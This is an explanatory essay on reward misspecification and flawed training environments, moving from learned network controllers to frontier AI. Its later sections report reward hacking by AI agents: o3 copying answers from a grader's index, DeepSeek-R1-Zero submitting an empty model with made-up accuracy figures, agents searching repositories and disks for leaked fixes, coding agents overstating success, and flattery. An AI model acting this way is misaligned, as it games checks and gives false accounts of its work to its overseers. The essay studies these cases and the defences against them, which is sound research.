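Orca has no explicit fairness term. Its designers argued that fairness would follow from its reward, which combines throughput and delay, and from the CUBIC-style rule that Orca adjusts. But when two Orca senders shared a medium queue, one consistently got less than half the throughput of the other. When an Orca sender competed with several CUBIC senders over a short queue, it got almost 100 times the throughput of the average CUBIC sender.

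*Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024) introduced Astraea, a controller that was trained with several senders at once and has fairness in its reward. In the basic test, it shared the link well as long as the round-trip time stayed within its training range of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Its fairness declined between 160 and 200 milliseconds. At 200 milliseconds, four senders quickly settled on very unequal shares, and the first to start kept the most. Adding fairness to the reward therefore helped, but mainly under conditions like those in training.

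Astraea's reward also penalises delay, so Astraea slows down when delay rises. CUBIC keeps sending until the queue is full. When the two share a link with a long queue, CUBIC drives up the delay, Astraea slows down, and CUBIC gets nearly the whole link. A term that protects users from delay can therefore leave Astraea's users with little bandwidth.

Two things weaken the claim that missing reward terms cause the unfairness. Orca and Astraea differ in much more than their rewards, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a fairness term. Hand-designed controllers such as BBR, which are not trained on a reward, can also be unfair. Two BBR senders shared a link very unequally when the queue was long, and a BBR sender took most of the bandwidth from CUBIC when the queue was short or medium.

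A smaller simulation study comes closer to isolating the reward. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report, rebuilt Aurora and changed one part of its training at a time. They measured fairness with Jain's index,

J = (x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N · (x₁² + … + x_N²))

where x₁ to x_N are the senders' throughputs. The index is 1 if all N senders get the same amount and 1/N if one of them gets everything. Two unmodified Aurora senders scored 0.90 on average, which is fairly equal and much better than the Sussex group found. Mbrice and Liu suggest that their Aurora learned to retreat quickly because its training included a lot of random packet loss, so two copies backed off together.

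When the same Aurora shared a link with CUBIC, it got 9.5 times as much throughput, 3.03 megabits per second against 0.32. That ratio overstates the harm to CUBIC, which lost on average 24 percent of the throughput it achieved alone on the same link. Much of the difference was probably capacity that CUBIC would not have used anyway, because it slows down even at random losses.

Mbrice and Liu then raised the penalty for packet loss from 2,000 to 8,000. Aurora's advantage over CUBIC fell from 9.5 to 5.2 times, and CUBIC's average loss of throughput fell to 12 percent. They also tested an explicit penalty for exceeding an estimated fair share, which increased Aurora's advantage over CUBIC to 13 times. They had chosen the strength of that penalty in tests against another Aurora sender. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

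Designers can also build fairness into the reward from the start. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) describes a reward under which every sender does best when the link is divided fairly. Each sender sees only its own traffic and compares its situation with a target. Senders on one side of the target slow down and those on the other speed up, until they settle at a single stable point where the link is full and the shares are equal. Designing such a reward requires knowing in advance that fairness matters and being able to define it mathematically, and congestion control meets both requirements.

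### Loopholes in the reward

In these cases a controller pursued its reward fairly directly, and something the formula left out got worse. Exploiting a loophole is different because the system collects reward by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. There seems to be no clearly documented case of a learned network controller doing this with its reward formula.

One of Mbrice and Liu's results may come close to reward hacking. They tested a sender with four strengths of the fair-share penalty against an unmodified Aurora sender. As the strength rose from 0.5 to 2, Jain's fairness index improved from 0.81 to 0.88. At a strength of 5, the index fell to 0.64, with the penalised sender taking 3.1 megabits per second and the other getting 0.4. In their tests, the penalised sender had the link to itself for the first 50 steps, and no penalty applied during that time. Mbrice and Liu conjecture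 that the controller had learned to take bandwidth in this period and then keep it. They did not test this explanation, and the result comes from a single training run.

*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) describes a better-understood loophole in a neighbouring field. Its learned controller, Decima, decides which jobs run next on a group of computers. If training episodes have a fixed length, Decima can learn to predict when an episode will end and put off large jobs until then. The reward does not penalise jobs left unfinished at the end, so this strategy earns the most reward, even though some large jobs never run. Decima's designers prevented this by ending episodes at random, with the same chance of ending at every moment, so Decima could not predict the end.

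Dharna and colleagues note that fixing a flawed reward usually means changing what it counts, while fixing a gap in the training environment means changing the environment. They add that the boundary between the two is fuzzy, and Decima's loophole is a borderline case. Decima's designers could have changed the reward to penalize unfinished jobs, but they changed the environment instead.

Small neural networks may be poor at finding loopholes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments in four simulated tasks. In one, a learned policy controls a car merging onto a highway and earns a proxy reward meant to encourage fast traffic. As the policy networks grew, they switched abruptly from letting the car merge to stopping it, which raised the proxy reward and sharply lowered the true one. Pensieve and Aurora are small and have few actions to choose from, so the lack of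 documented loopholes in networking gives little reassurance about larger systems.

### Tests, ratings and goblins

Developers of frontier models also train on proxies. Rogero's examples include unit tests as a proxy for working code and user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Ratings can reward flattery, as OpenAI found with a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

Unit tests have the same weakness as Aurora's formula. They measure something that matters but usually leave out much else. A grader that checks only a program's output gives the same score to clear code and to code nobody can maintain. It also doesn't check whether the model describes its work truthfully. Rogero cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that coding agents in real sessions often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained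 severe cases. The analysis does not establish the cause, so a reward that didn't account for honest reporting is only a plausible explanation.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another case, in which ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and traces it to a specific reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but staff and users noticed a much larger one with GPT-5.4.

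ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", which was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nobody had intended this preference. The reward was supposed to measure a playful style, and creature metaphors were an easy way to score well on it.

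This resembles the bitrate case more than the fairness case. The Nerdy reward gave credit for goblins whether or not they improved the answer, just as Pensieve's reward counted bits whether or not they improved the picture. Both proxies were reasonable on average, and training increased the part of each that was easy to produce.

But an engineer can see that Pensieve's formula contains bitrate and ask whether bitrate is the right measure. OpenAI had to discover the preference for goblins from the outputs, because it was hidden inside a learned reward.

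The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI believes that the style transferred between settings, and that reusing the model's answers as training examples could then strengthen it. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

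OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention them. A rewarded habit could not spread this way in Pensieve, because each reward formula had its own network, which did only one task.

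### How much a designer can write down

In frontier AI, as in networking, training may sacrifice whatever the reward omits, most likely when preserving it would lower the reward. Under Aurora's formula, a sender loses 10 points for every packet per second it leaves to another sender, so training directly discourages sharing. A coding agent with limited time faces a similar trade-off if its reward depends only on passing tests, because working on readable code or a careful report leaves less time for passing the tests.

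Leaving a quality out of the reward does not always cause harm. Mbrice and Liu's two Aurora senders shared a link fairly evenly although their reward had no fairness term, apparently as a side effect of training that had made them cautious. The fairness disappeared when an Aurora sender competed with one using CUBIC. A designer who finds an unrewarded quality after training therefore has little reason to expect it to persist under different conditions.

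The remedies carry over less well to frontier AI. A network operator can describe most of what matters with a few measurable quantities, such as throughput, delay, loss, each sender's share, picture quality and stalls. SSIM and Jain's index both predate Pensieve and Aurora. Researchers knew what the two rewards left out and could measure it, even if they had practical reasons for leaving it out. The remaining work was to add terms, choose weights and train under a wide enough range of conditions, which Astraea's results show is still difficult.

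The list for networking is arguably incomplete too. Viewers disagree about stalls, and Huang and Wu turned to human ratings because existing formulas did not capture those differences. Some tasks for frontier models, however, are easy to specify. If a model has to make a program run faster without changing its output, speed and correctness cover most of what the user wants. The contrast therefore depends on the task as well as the type of system.

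The gap between the measured reward and the wanted result is still large for most of the work that frontier models do. Nobody writing a reward for a playful style would have thought to include a term for how often goblins appear, and even a developer who anticipated goblins would probably have missed pigeons. Developers can write longer rubrics or train a reward model on people's judgements, but a learned reward can contain preferences that nobody chose. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins once people had complained about them, but exaggerated claims of success have no such telltale word, so they are harder to count and easier to miss.

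## Exploiting the simulator or the training environment

Even a well-chosen reward fails if the training environment computes it from events that would not happen in reality. Pensieve learned entirely in a simulator, and coding agents learn on software tasks that developers assemble in bulk. Some flaws in these environments only teach a system something false, while others let it collect reward without doing the task.

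### How replay works

Simulators for video streaming, including Pensieve's, mostly replay recordings of real connections. Mao and colleagues at Facebook used more than 100,000 recorded viewing sessions. If b is the number of seconds of video in the buffer, s the size of the chunk, c the recorded speed and T the chunk's duration, the simulated download takes s/c seconds and the buffer afterwards is

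max(0, b − s/c) + T

and the video stalls whenever s/c is greater than b.

This calculation assumes that the connection would have had the same speed whatever the player requested. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) explains why that is often false. The sender's congestion control needs time to find how fast it can send and to reach a fair share of the link when other traffic is using it. A small chunk may finish downloading before that happens, so a player that requests small chunks measures a lower speed than one that requests large chunks on the same connection.

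Suppose a link can carry 8 megabits per second, but every download loses half a second before it reaches that speed. (The numbers are invented.)

| Size of chunk | Real download time | Measured speed | Download time in replay, using the speed measured for the other chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 megabits | 1.0 seconds | 4.0 megabits per second | 0.6 seconds |
| 16 megabits | 2.5 seconds | 6.4 megabits per second | 4.0 seconds |

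Replay overestimates the download time of large chunks if a cautious controller made the recording. With 3 seconds of video in the buffer, replay predicts a one-second stall that would not happen. If a bolder controller made the recording, replay underestimates the download time of small chunks.

Alomar and colleagues found this effect in data from Puffer. Puffer assigns controllers to viewers at random, so every controller should get a similar mix of connections. But the measured speeds differed between viewers with buffer-based control and viewers with BOLA2, another hand-written rule. When Alomar and colleagues simulated buffer-based control on recordings from BOLA2's viewers, the simulated buffer levels were closer to BOLA2's real levels than to those of buffer-based control.

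Replaying recordings of network speed also leaves out some features of the Internet, including changes in delay and competing traffic, as Yan and colleagues point out. The recordings may miss rare extremes, both in the network and in viewers' behaviour, such as very long sessions.

Researchers still use replay because it lets them run several controllers under identical conditions, so none gets better connections by chance. Reinforcement learning could in principle train a controller on live viewers instead, but Yan and colleagues expect this to be extremely slow, because chance variation hides the effect of a small change in the controller's behaviour.

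### Correcting the recordings

CausalSim is an attempt to remove the bias that the recording controller leaves behind. It treats the measured speed m as the product of two causes, the controller's choice a and a hidden network condition u, such as the capacity of the slowest link:

m = F(a, u)

If we knew u and F, we could calculate the speed for any other choice. But a recording contains the outcome of only one choice at each moment, and it never includes u.

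Random assignment supplies the missing information. Because chance decided which viewers got which controller, u should have the same distribution in every group. Alomar and colleagues train one neural network to estimate u from the recordings, a second to guess from that estimate which controller was running, and a third to predict what happens next. They train the first and third networks to minimise

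prediction error − κ × error of the guessing network

where κ sets the balance between the two terms. The estimate of u must therefore be good enough for prediction while giving the second network nothing to go on. If the second network can do no better than chance, the controller's influence has been separated from the network's.

To test the method, Alomar and colleagues hid one controller's data and predicted its results from the other controllers' recordings. The data covered more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections. CausalSim's estimates of the share of time stalled were off by 2 to 28 percent, compared with 49 to 68 percent for ordinary replay. A neural network trained on the same recordings with plain supervised learning was off by 29 to 187 percent, so a learned simulator is not always better than a formula. CausalSim also made mistakes in close cases. It correctly predicted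 that two versions of the BOLA rule would perform similarly, but ranked them in the wrong order.

In an earlier trial, BOLA1, the first of those versions, had stalled 82 percent more than buffer-based control. Alomar and colleagues suspected that poor settings were the cause, and used CausalSim to try more than 150 variants of the two rules in two days. They then tested one retuned version of BOLA1 live on Puffer. CausalSim had predicted that buffer-based control would stall 58 percent more than the retuned version, and it actually stalled 43 percent more, with similar picture quality. Ordinary replay had predicted that every variant of BOLA1 would stall more than buffer-based control, so an engineer who trusted it would have rejected the retuned version.

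This is strong evidence that replay can reverse a comparison, though it comes from a single variant on slow connections. CausalSim's use is limited because it needs data from a randomized trial of several different controllers, which few researchers have. It also assumes that the controller does not affect the hidden condition u. That is plausible when one viewer's player picks chunk sizes, but much less so in congestion control, where other senders slow down or speed up in response.

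### Two attempts to train on better data

Yan and colleagues ran two experiments on Puffer that show what more realistic data can and cannot repair.

The emulator-trained version of Fugu did worse with live viewers than every other controller, including the normal Fugu, which has the same design. The emulator ran Puffer's server software and automated browsers over a network with a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds and a capacity that followed recordings of American broadband lines. The live comparison ran between January and April 2019 and covered 44,326 streams.

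Since only the training data differed, this result supports better data as a remedy, at least for a forecaster. It does not show which feature of the emulator hurt performance. Speeds in the broadband recordings had a very different distribution from those on Puffer. The fixed delay may also have mattered, because Fugu's predictor takes round-trip time as an input and could learn little from the emulator about how it varies on real connections.

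Yan and colleagues compared a Fugu retrained daily with older versions, trained on Puffer data as much as 11 months earlier, and did not detect a benefit from daily retraining.

In the second experiment, which covered 244,028 streams in January 2020, Pensieve improved after training on Puffer recordings but remained significantly worse than buffer-based control and Fugu.

One likely reason is that Pensieve still trained by replay. The new recordings gave it a realistic range of speeds, but the simulator still treated each speed as independent of the chunk requested. Fugu's predictor trained on each chunk's size and transmission time, so it could learn that the two are not proportional. When Yan and colleagues replaced this predictor with one that forecast speed and ignored chunk size, the forecasts became much less accurate.

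The bitrate reward and the missing SSIM data are also possible causes, so the comparison does not prove that replay was the cause. It also leaves open whether reinforcement learning on recordings can work for streaming. *Plume* (2023) describes a later controller, Gelato, whose training records include the size and picture quality of each version of a chunk. Gelato's developers tested it on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023.

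### Misled by an error, or acting on a flaw

A controller can fail because its simulator was wrong without having exploited the simulator. If replay exaggerates the download time of large chunks, a controller trained on it learns to avoid them. This would be the right behavior if the simulator were accurate, but it reduces the controller's reward on real connections. A controller exploits the simulator when training pushes it towards an error because the error increases its reward. The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground did this, since its score depended on physics that the simulator got wrong.

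The boundary between the two is not sharp. Training keeps whatever policy scores best, and a policy is more likely to score best if the simulator's errors happen to favour it. One could test for exploitation by correcting a suspected error and scoring the same controller again. If its advantage over a reference policy disappears, the advantage came from the error.

The network studies discussed here provide evidence only of the first kind of failure, in which inaccurate simulators mislead controllers and engineers. None reports a learned controller that found and exploited a particular simulator artefact. The nearest case is still the job scheduler Decima, whose loophole came from the fixed length of its training episodes rather than from an error in how the simulator modelled computers.

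This absence is weak evidence that such exploits don't happen. A streaming controller that had exploited replay would score well in simulation and disappointingly in live use, but so would one that had learned from bad data, and researchers seldom check which occurred. Still, there are reasons to expect few exploits. A controller with six possible actions can reach only a small part of its simulator's errors, and the known errors of replay make some choices look somewhat better or worse than they are but don't give reward for nothing.

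### Algorithms written by language models

Language models can now write controllers, and the simulators that score these programs must handle a much wider range of behaviour. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach AI-driven research for systems. A model receives a description of the problem, perhaps with the simulator's code, and writes an algorithm. An evaluator runs the algorithm on a fixed set of workloads and scores it. The software then selects some of the earlier programs, adds them and their scores to the next prompt, and repeats the process. The model's weights don't change, so the search improves only the program.

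The evaluator is usually a simulator, because it can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system and the real system's code is often too long to fit in a prompt. The method works well on many problems. A second paper by Cheng, Liu and colleagues, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), applied it to ten tasks, usually for less than 30 dollars each. One program matched a company's unpublished program at balancing a large language model's load across processors, and ran 13 times faster. Another, for congestion control in a data centre, cut queue lengths by 49 percent at similar throughput.

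One program, given the task of finding the cheapest way to copy data between several clouds, cut the cost by 90 percent by not sending some of the data. In the load-balancing task, processors had to share the work of many "experts", the specialised parts of a language model, and a program evened out the load by giving 97 percent of the experts no weight. In a third task, which was to place models on processors with limited memory, a program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.

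These cases differ from Pensieve's trouble with replay. The first program could score well even if the cloud simulator's prices and speeds were accurate, because the evaluator did not check that all the data had arrived. All three cases count as reward hacking by the test used earlier, since each program scored well on the same runs in which it failed to do the task.

Cheng and colleagues argue that performance problems suit this method because solutions are easy to verify. For example, they say, one can readily check whether a load balancer schedules every task. Their own cases show the limit of this argument. A check that every expert has at least one copy was easy to write, but they added it only after a program had exploited its absence. Human engineers had probably never needed such a rule, because few would submit a load balancer that leaves out nearly all of the load.

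The first paper recommends combining several signals, such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and including adversarial tests. The second adds that developers should restrict which code the model may change. Programs that the model could rewrite in full exploited their evaluators more often and more subtly than programs in which it could edit only a marked section. Such a restriction could have kept the memory limit outside the editable section. Full rewrites allow more varied solutions, though, so the paper recommends switching to them when the search needs more variety.

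Both papers also note that how faithful a simulator must be depends on the solutions the search might explore, as well as on the system being simulated. A simulator that is good enough to compare two human designs may therefore be unsafe as a target for automated search. As a partial answer, Cheng and colleagues propose a sequence of evaluators, from a cost model that needs little compute, through more detailed simulators and emulators, to the real system.

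The first paper treats overfitting and reward hacking as separate failures. Overfitted programs contain narrow or hard-coded solutions that do worse on workloads outside the test set, and using a broader range of workloads helps against this. That remedy resembles retraining Pensieve on Puffer recordings, but it would not have stopped a program from leaving out data, because leaving out data lowers the cost on every workload.

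### Agents that exploit their graders

An agent with a command shell can look for such gaps while it works. Thaman measured how often 13 language models did so in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, whose tasks include cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Every task can be solved honestly. The benchmark separately records whether the agent solved the task and whether it took a forbidden shortcut, so one run can count as both correct and exploitative.

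In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the files, find an index belonging to the grader, and copy the answers from it. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and noticed that it never opened the model file. It then submitted an empty model file and made-up accuracy figures, which passed the visible checks.

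Overall rates of such exploits ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models are now well behind the frontier, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, and the comparisons between conditions are more informative.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pre-training, but DeepSeek refined V3 mainly on examples and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model. In one comparison, V3 exploited the environment in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero's rate was at least 11 percentage points higher in every family of tasks.

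This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make exploitation more common, but it does not isolate the cause because, as Thaman points out, all of the training after pre-training differed between the two models. Other companies' models show the same pattern, but they differ in even more ways. For example, the rate was 0.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. The Claude 4.5 models suggest that reinforcement learning does not necessarily lead to exploitation. They took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, and Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of their broader training, which aimed at safety and helpfulness.

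Thaman also tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and together.

| Environment | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step was really carried out | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

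Together they removed 88 percent of the exploits, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Thaman had not planted weaknesses in the original environment but modelled it on common practice, in which the grading scripts often sit in the same workspace as the task. Developers could therefore probably prevent many exploits with little effort. In the log task, o3 solved the problem without an exploit once it could no longer reach the index.

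Two other results make the hardening figures less reassuring. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, the exploit rate did not fall for any of the 13 models. It rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 commands on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones, which suggests that shortcuts become more attractive as honest work gets longer. The rates also rose sharply in chains of five linked tasks, where for the first time the agent had to produce something it could not check itself. The true rates may also be higher, because the benchmark's fixed rules detect only known kinds of exploit.

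### Answers left in the repository

Much of the training and testing of coding agents uses real bugs from public software projects. The developer resets a project's repository, which stores its code and the history of changes, to a point before the bug was fixed. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem. Its reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed.

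Resetting a repository to an earlier version can leave later versions, including the fix, in storage. Git, the standard system for recording changes to code, keeps each version and uses named pointers to mark the current one. A reset only moves a pointer, so an agent that knows the right commands can read any later versions that nobody has deleted.

NIST reported in 2025 that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular bug-fixing benchmark, had caught agents searching the repository's history for later versions of the code. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) studied three models with public weights on two other benchmarks and found that the agents took answers from the repository's history, the project's public code and memory of their training data. Telling the agents to construct original solutions sharply reduced these shortcuts, with little effect on how well they solved problems. The study still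 concludes that instructions cannot replace isolating the agent from the answers.

It is hard to say whether copying a leaked fix counts as reward hacking, because the copied code usually works. A user who only wants the bug gone might be glad that the agent found an existing repair, but the developer of a training environment wants the agent to learn to repair bugs that nobody has repaired yet, which copying does not help with. The hidden tests measure the code accurately, but the environment contains an answer that would not exist for a new bug. This flaw is the closest parallel in frontier AI to a faulty simulator. Unlike in replay, the agent gets the full reward by seeking out the flaw.

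*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested what agents do when the existing fix has been removed. It gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times on each task. Gui had removed all later versions from the repositories and blocked the network, but nearly every model still searched for the fix. The agents usually tried to solve the problem first and searched when they got stuck. They looked through named versions, then Git's raw storage, then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. No model searched on two of the easier tasks, one of which was adding a file type to a list.

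Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. The only suspicious pattern Gui recorded for it was looking at installed packages during a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

Gui attributes this habit to training in environments that leaked answers. That would explain why the models kept searching when the searches could not succeed, and why different models used similar commands. But the study did not examine how any of the models were trained. A model could also have learned the commands from ordinary text about Git, and could search for a published fix because programmers often do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models, some on repositories that leak answers and others on clean ones.

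Cleaning a repository after training protects the score, but in Gui's tests it did not stop the attempts. If leaks in training cause the habit, developers need to clean their environments before training begins. The searches can also do harm when no grader is involved. In Gui's sandbox they reached only a disposable copy of a file system, but on a programmer's own computer the same commands would reach private files, other projects and passwords.

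## Randomized field trials as a check on the score

A field trial can reveal what a simulator gets wrong, because it uses real users. The experimenter randomly assigns each user to one of several systems, so the groups' connections and habits differ only by chance. The experimenter then measures the service each group received. Technology companies routinely run such trials and call them A/B tests.

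### The Puffer trial

Yan and colleagues built a website, Puffer, to run this kind of trial on streaming controllers. It streamed six American television channels free to anyone who visited. Some viewers came through advertisements or press articles, and others took part for pay through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. All the controllers ran on Puffer's server and the browser played whatever arrived, so viewers did not know which controller they had.

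The main trial covered about eight months of 2019, from 26 January to 7 August and from 30 August to 16 October. The server picked one of five controllers at random for each visit and kept it when the viewer changed channel. Yan and colleagues analysed the data by stream, and each change of channel started a new stream. They left out 57 percent of the streams, nearly all because the viewer had watched for less than four seconds. The remaining 637,189 streams contained 13.1 years of video. Leaving out data after random assignment can bias a trial, for example if one controller drives away more viewers in the first seconds, but the excluded share was almost the same for all five controllers.

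| Controller | Time stalled | Average SSIM | Variation in SSIM | Average time on the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB | 33.6 ± 0.9 minutes |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB | 30.8 ± 0.8 minutes |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB | 32.1 ± 0.8 minutes |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB | 31.6 ± 0.8 minutes |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB | 31.0 ± 0.8 minutes |

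Only Fugu did better than buffer-based control on both stalls and picture quality.

Viewers with Fugu also stayed 5 to 9 percent longer on average. The difference came entirely from the 4 percent of visits that lasted more than three hours, and Yan and colleagues could not fully explain it. People may have stayed longer because they noticed the better service, but viewing time also includes time when a player is left running with no one watching.

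### Why the simple rule did well

Buffer-based control can't act on a bad forecast because it makes none, whereas MPC relies on a forecast and requests too much data if the connection suddenly slows down. Yan and colleagues blame unrepresentative recordings, but they also suggest that cleverer decision-making may make a controller more brittle.

Experiments with Fugu support this explanation. One version forecast a single transmission time instead of a probability distribution over possible times, and stalled five times as much as the normal Fugu without a significantly better picture. Another used a linear formula in place of the neural network and stalled 2.5 times as much. Planning ahead therefore helped only when the forecasts were good and included their uncertainty.

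Most viewers also had connections fast enough that any sensible controller would work well. Connections slower than 6 megabits per second accounted for only 14 percent of viewing time but 83 percent of the stalls, so a sophisticated controller had few chances to outperform a simple one. The SSIM data that buffer-based control received also gave it an advantage over Pensieve.

Reinforcement learning can also do well in the field, so the trial does not show that simple rules will always match it. *Plume* reports that Gelato, a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, stalled 78 percent less than Fugu and was the first controller on Puffer to improve both stalls and picture quality by a statistically significant amount. Slow connections were scarce in the training recordings, so Gelato's developers grouped the recordings by type and trained more often on the groups the controller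 could learn most from.

### How much data a trial needs

Stalls are so rare that it is hard to compare controllers by how much they stall. Only 4 percent of the streams in the main trial had any stalls, and these lasted 7.9 days in total, or about 38 hours per controller. If a few viewers with terrible connections happen to get the same controller and stall for a combined extra hour, that controller's total rises by nearly 3 percent. Statisticians call such data heavy-tailed, meaning that a small number of extreme cases make up much of the total.

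Yan and colleagues estimated the effect of luck by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew random samples of the recorded streams and recalculated the share of time stalled. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error was between 13 and 21 percent of that share. With one year per controller, they could not have distinguished a real 20 percent reduction in stalling from chance.

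The researchers calculated that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15 percent. That estimate looks too low for stalls, given the margins of error in their own trial. It also casts doubt on earlier papers that reported gains of this size after real-world tests lasting hours or days.

Smaller differences take far more data to detect, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Detecting a 5 percent difference instead of a 15 percent one takes nine times as much video, about 18 years. Puffer had about 60 viewers at a time, so it needed 12 days to collect two years of video and would need more than three months to collect 18. YouTube, which Yan and colleagues understood to be serving more than 60 million streams at any moment, would collect two years of video in about a second. For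 a company of that size, flaws in the trial's design matter more than chance.

### Thirty million sessions at Facebook

Mao and colleagues at Facebook trained a streaming controller by reinforcement learning and compared it with the company's existing hand-written rule for a week. The comparison covered more than 30 million viewing sessions, enough to look for very small differences.

They wanted higher video quality without more stalls but had no formula for weighing the two in the reward, so they searched for the weights. They trained controllers with 64 random combinations of weights, tested each controller on recordings kept out of training, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next combinations. The goal was the highest video quality among controllers that stalled at most 5 percent more than the existing rule. The whole search ran in the simulator, so the live trial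 was a separate check on the result.

The engineers found that the neural network's choices were close to linear, and deployed a formula in its place. The formula adds a multiple of the predicted connection speed, a multiple of the buffer level and a constant. In simulation it caused 0.8 percent more stalling than the network on average, but an engineer could read it and check that it was safe. Engineers can't replace a frontier model this way, because nobody can reduce one to a formula that simple.

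In the live trial, the learned controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6 percent and lowered the stall rate by 0.4 percent. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, it raised bitrate by 5.9 percent and lowered stalls by 2.4 percent. The bitrate gain was clearly more than chance, but Yan and colleagues point out that the overall change in stalls could have been due to chance, even with 30 million sessions.

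These gains are much smaller than the 12 to 25 percent that Pensieve's designers reported from their own tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because Facebook's trial ran mostly on well-connected desktop and laptop computers and used a rule that engineers had already tuned as the baseline. The trial also measured picture quality by bitrate, which was part of the reward, so it could not check whether bitrate was a good proxy for quality.

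### When the two groups share a link

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if one group's treatment does not affect the other group, but on a shared link it often does. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem congestion interference.

Suppose ten applications share a 10-gigabit-per-second link that divides its capacity equally among connections. An engineer wants to know whether each application should open two connections instead of one.

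| Applications with two connections | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

An A/B test compares the two groups at a single split. Whatever the split, the applications with two connections get twice as much as the others, so the engineer concludes that two connections are better. But if every application switches to two connections, each gets the same amount as when they all used one.

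Spang and colleagues express the difference with two formulas. Let p be the share of traffic that gets the new method, and let T(p) and C(p) be the average results for traffic with and without it. An A/B test measures

T(p) − C(p)

but a company deciding whether to adopt the method everywhere needs to know

T(1) − C(0)

In the example, the first is 0.91 gigabits per second when one application has two connections, and the second is zero. When Spang and colleagues ran the experiment on real equipment, throughput matched the example. They also found an increase in resent data that the A/B comparison missed. Within each test, both groups had to resend the same share of their data, but that share tripled when all ten applications switched.

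An A/B test can make a change look better or worse than it is. In the same laboratory, a few BBR senders among CUBIC senders got far more throughput than the rest, and so did a few CUBIC senders among BBR senders. An operator relying on an A/B test would therefore have switched to whichever rule was rarer, although throughput was the same when all senders used BBR as when all used CUBIC. Pacing, which spaces packets out evenly, seemed to halve throughput in every A/B test. When all the traffic used pacing, throughput did not fall and far less data had to be resent.

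Interference matters for reward hacking because a controller can do well in a field trial by harming the comparison group. A congestion controller that raises its reward by taking other senders' bandwidth will do very well in an ordinary A/B test, both because its own traffic speeds up and because the comparison group's traffic slows down.

Spang and colleagues also found interference on a commercial network. In 2020, Netflix capped its bitrates in many countries to relieve networks during the pandemic, and congestion eased. Yet an A/B test suggested that capping made throughput slightly worse. To find out why, the researchers used two busy links between Netflix and the same internet provider. For five days they capped 95 percent of the sessions on one link and 5 percent on the other, about 14 million sessions in all.

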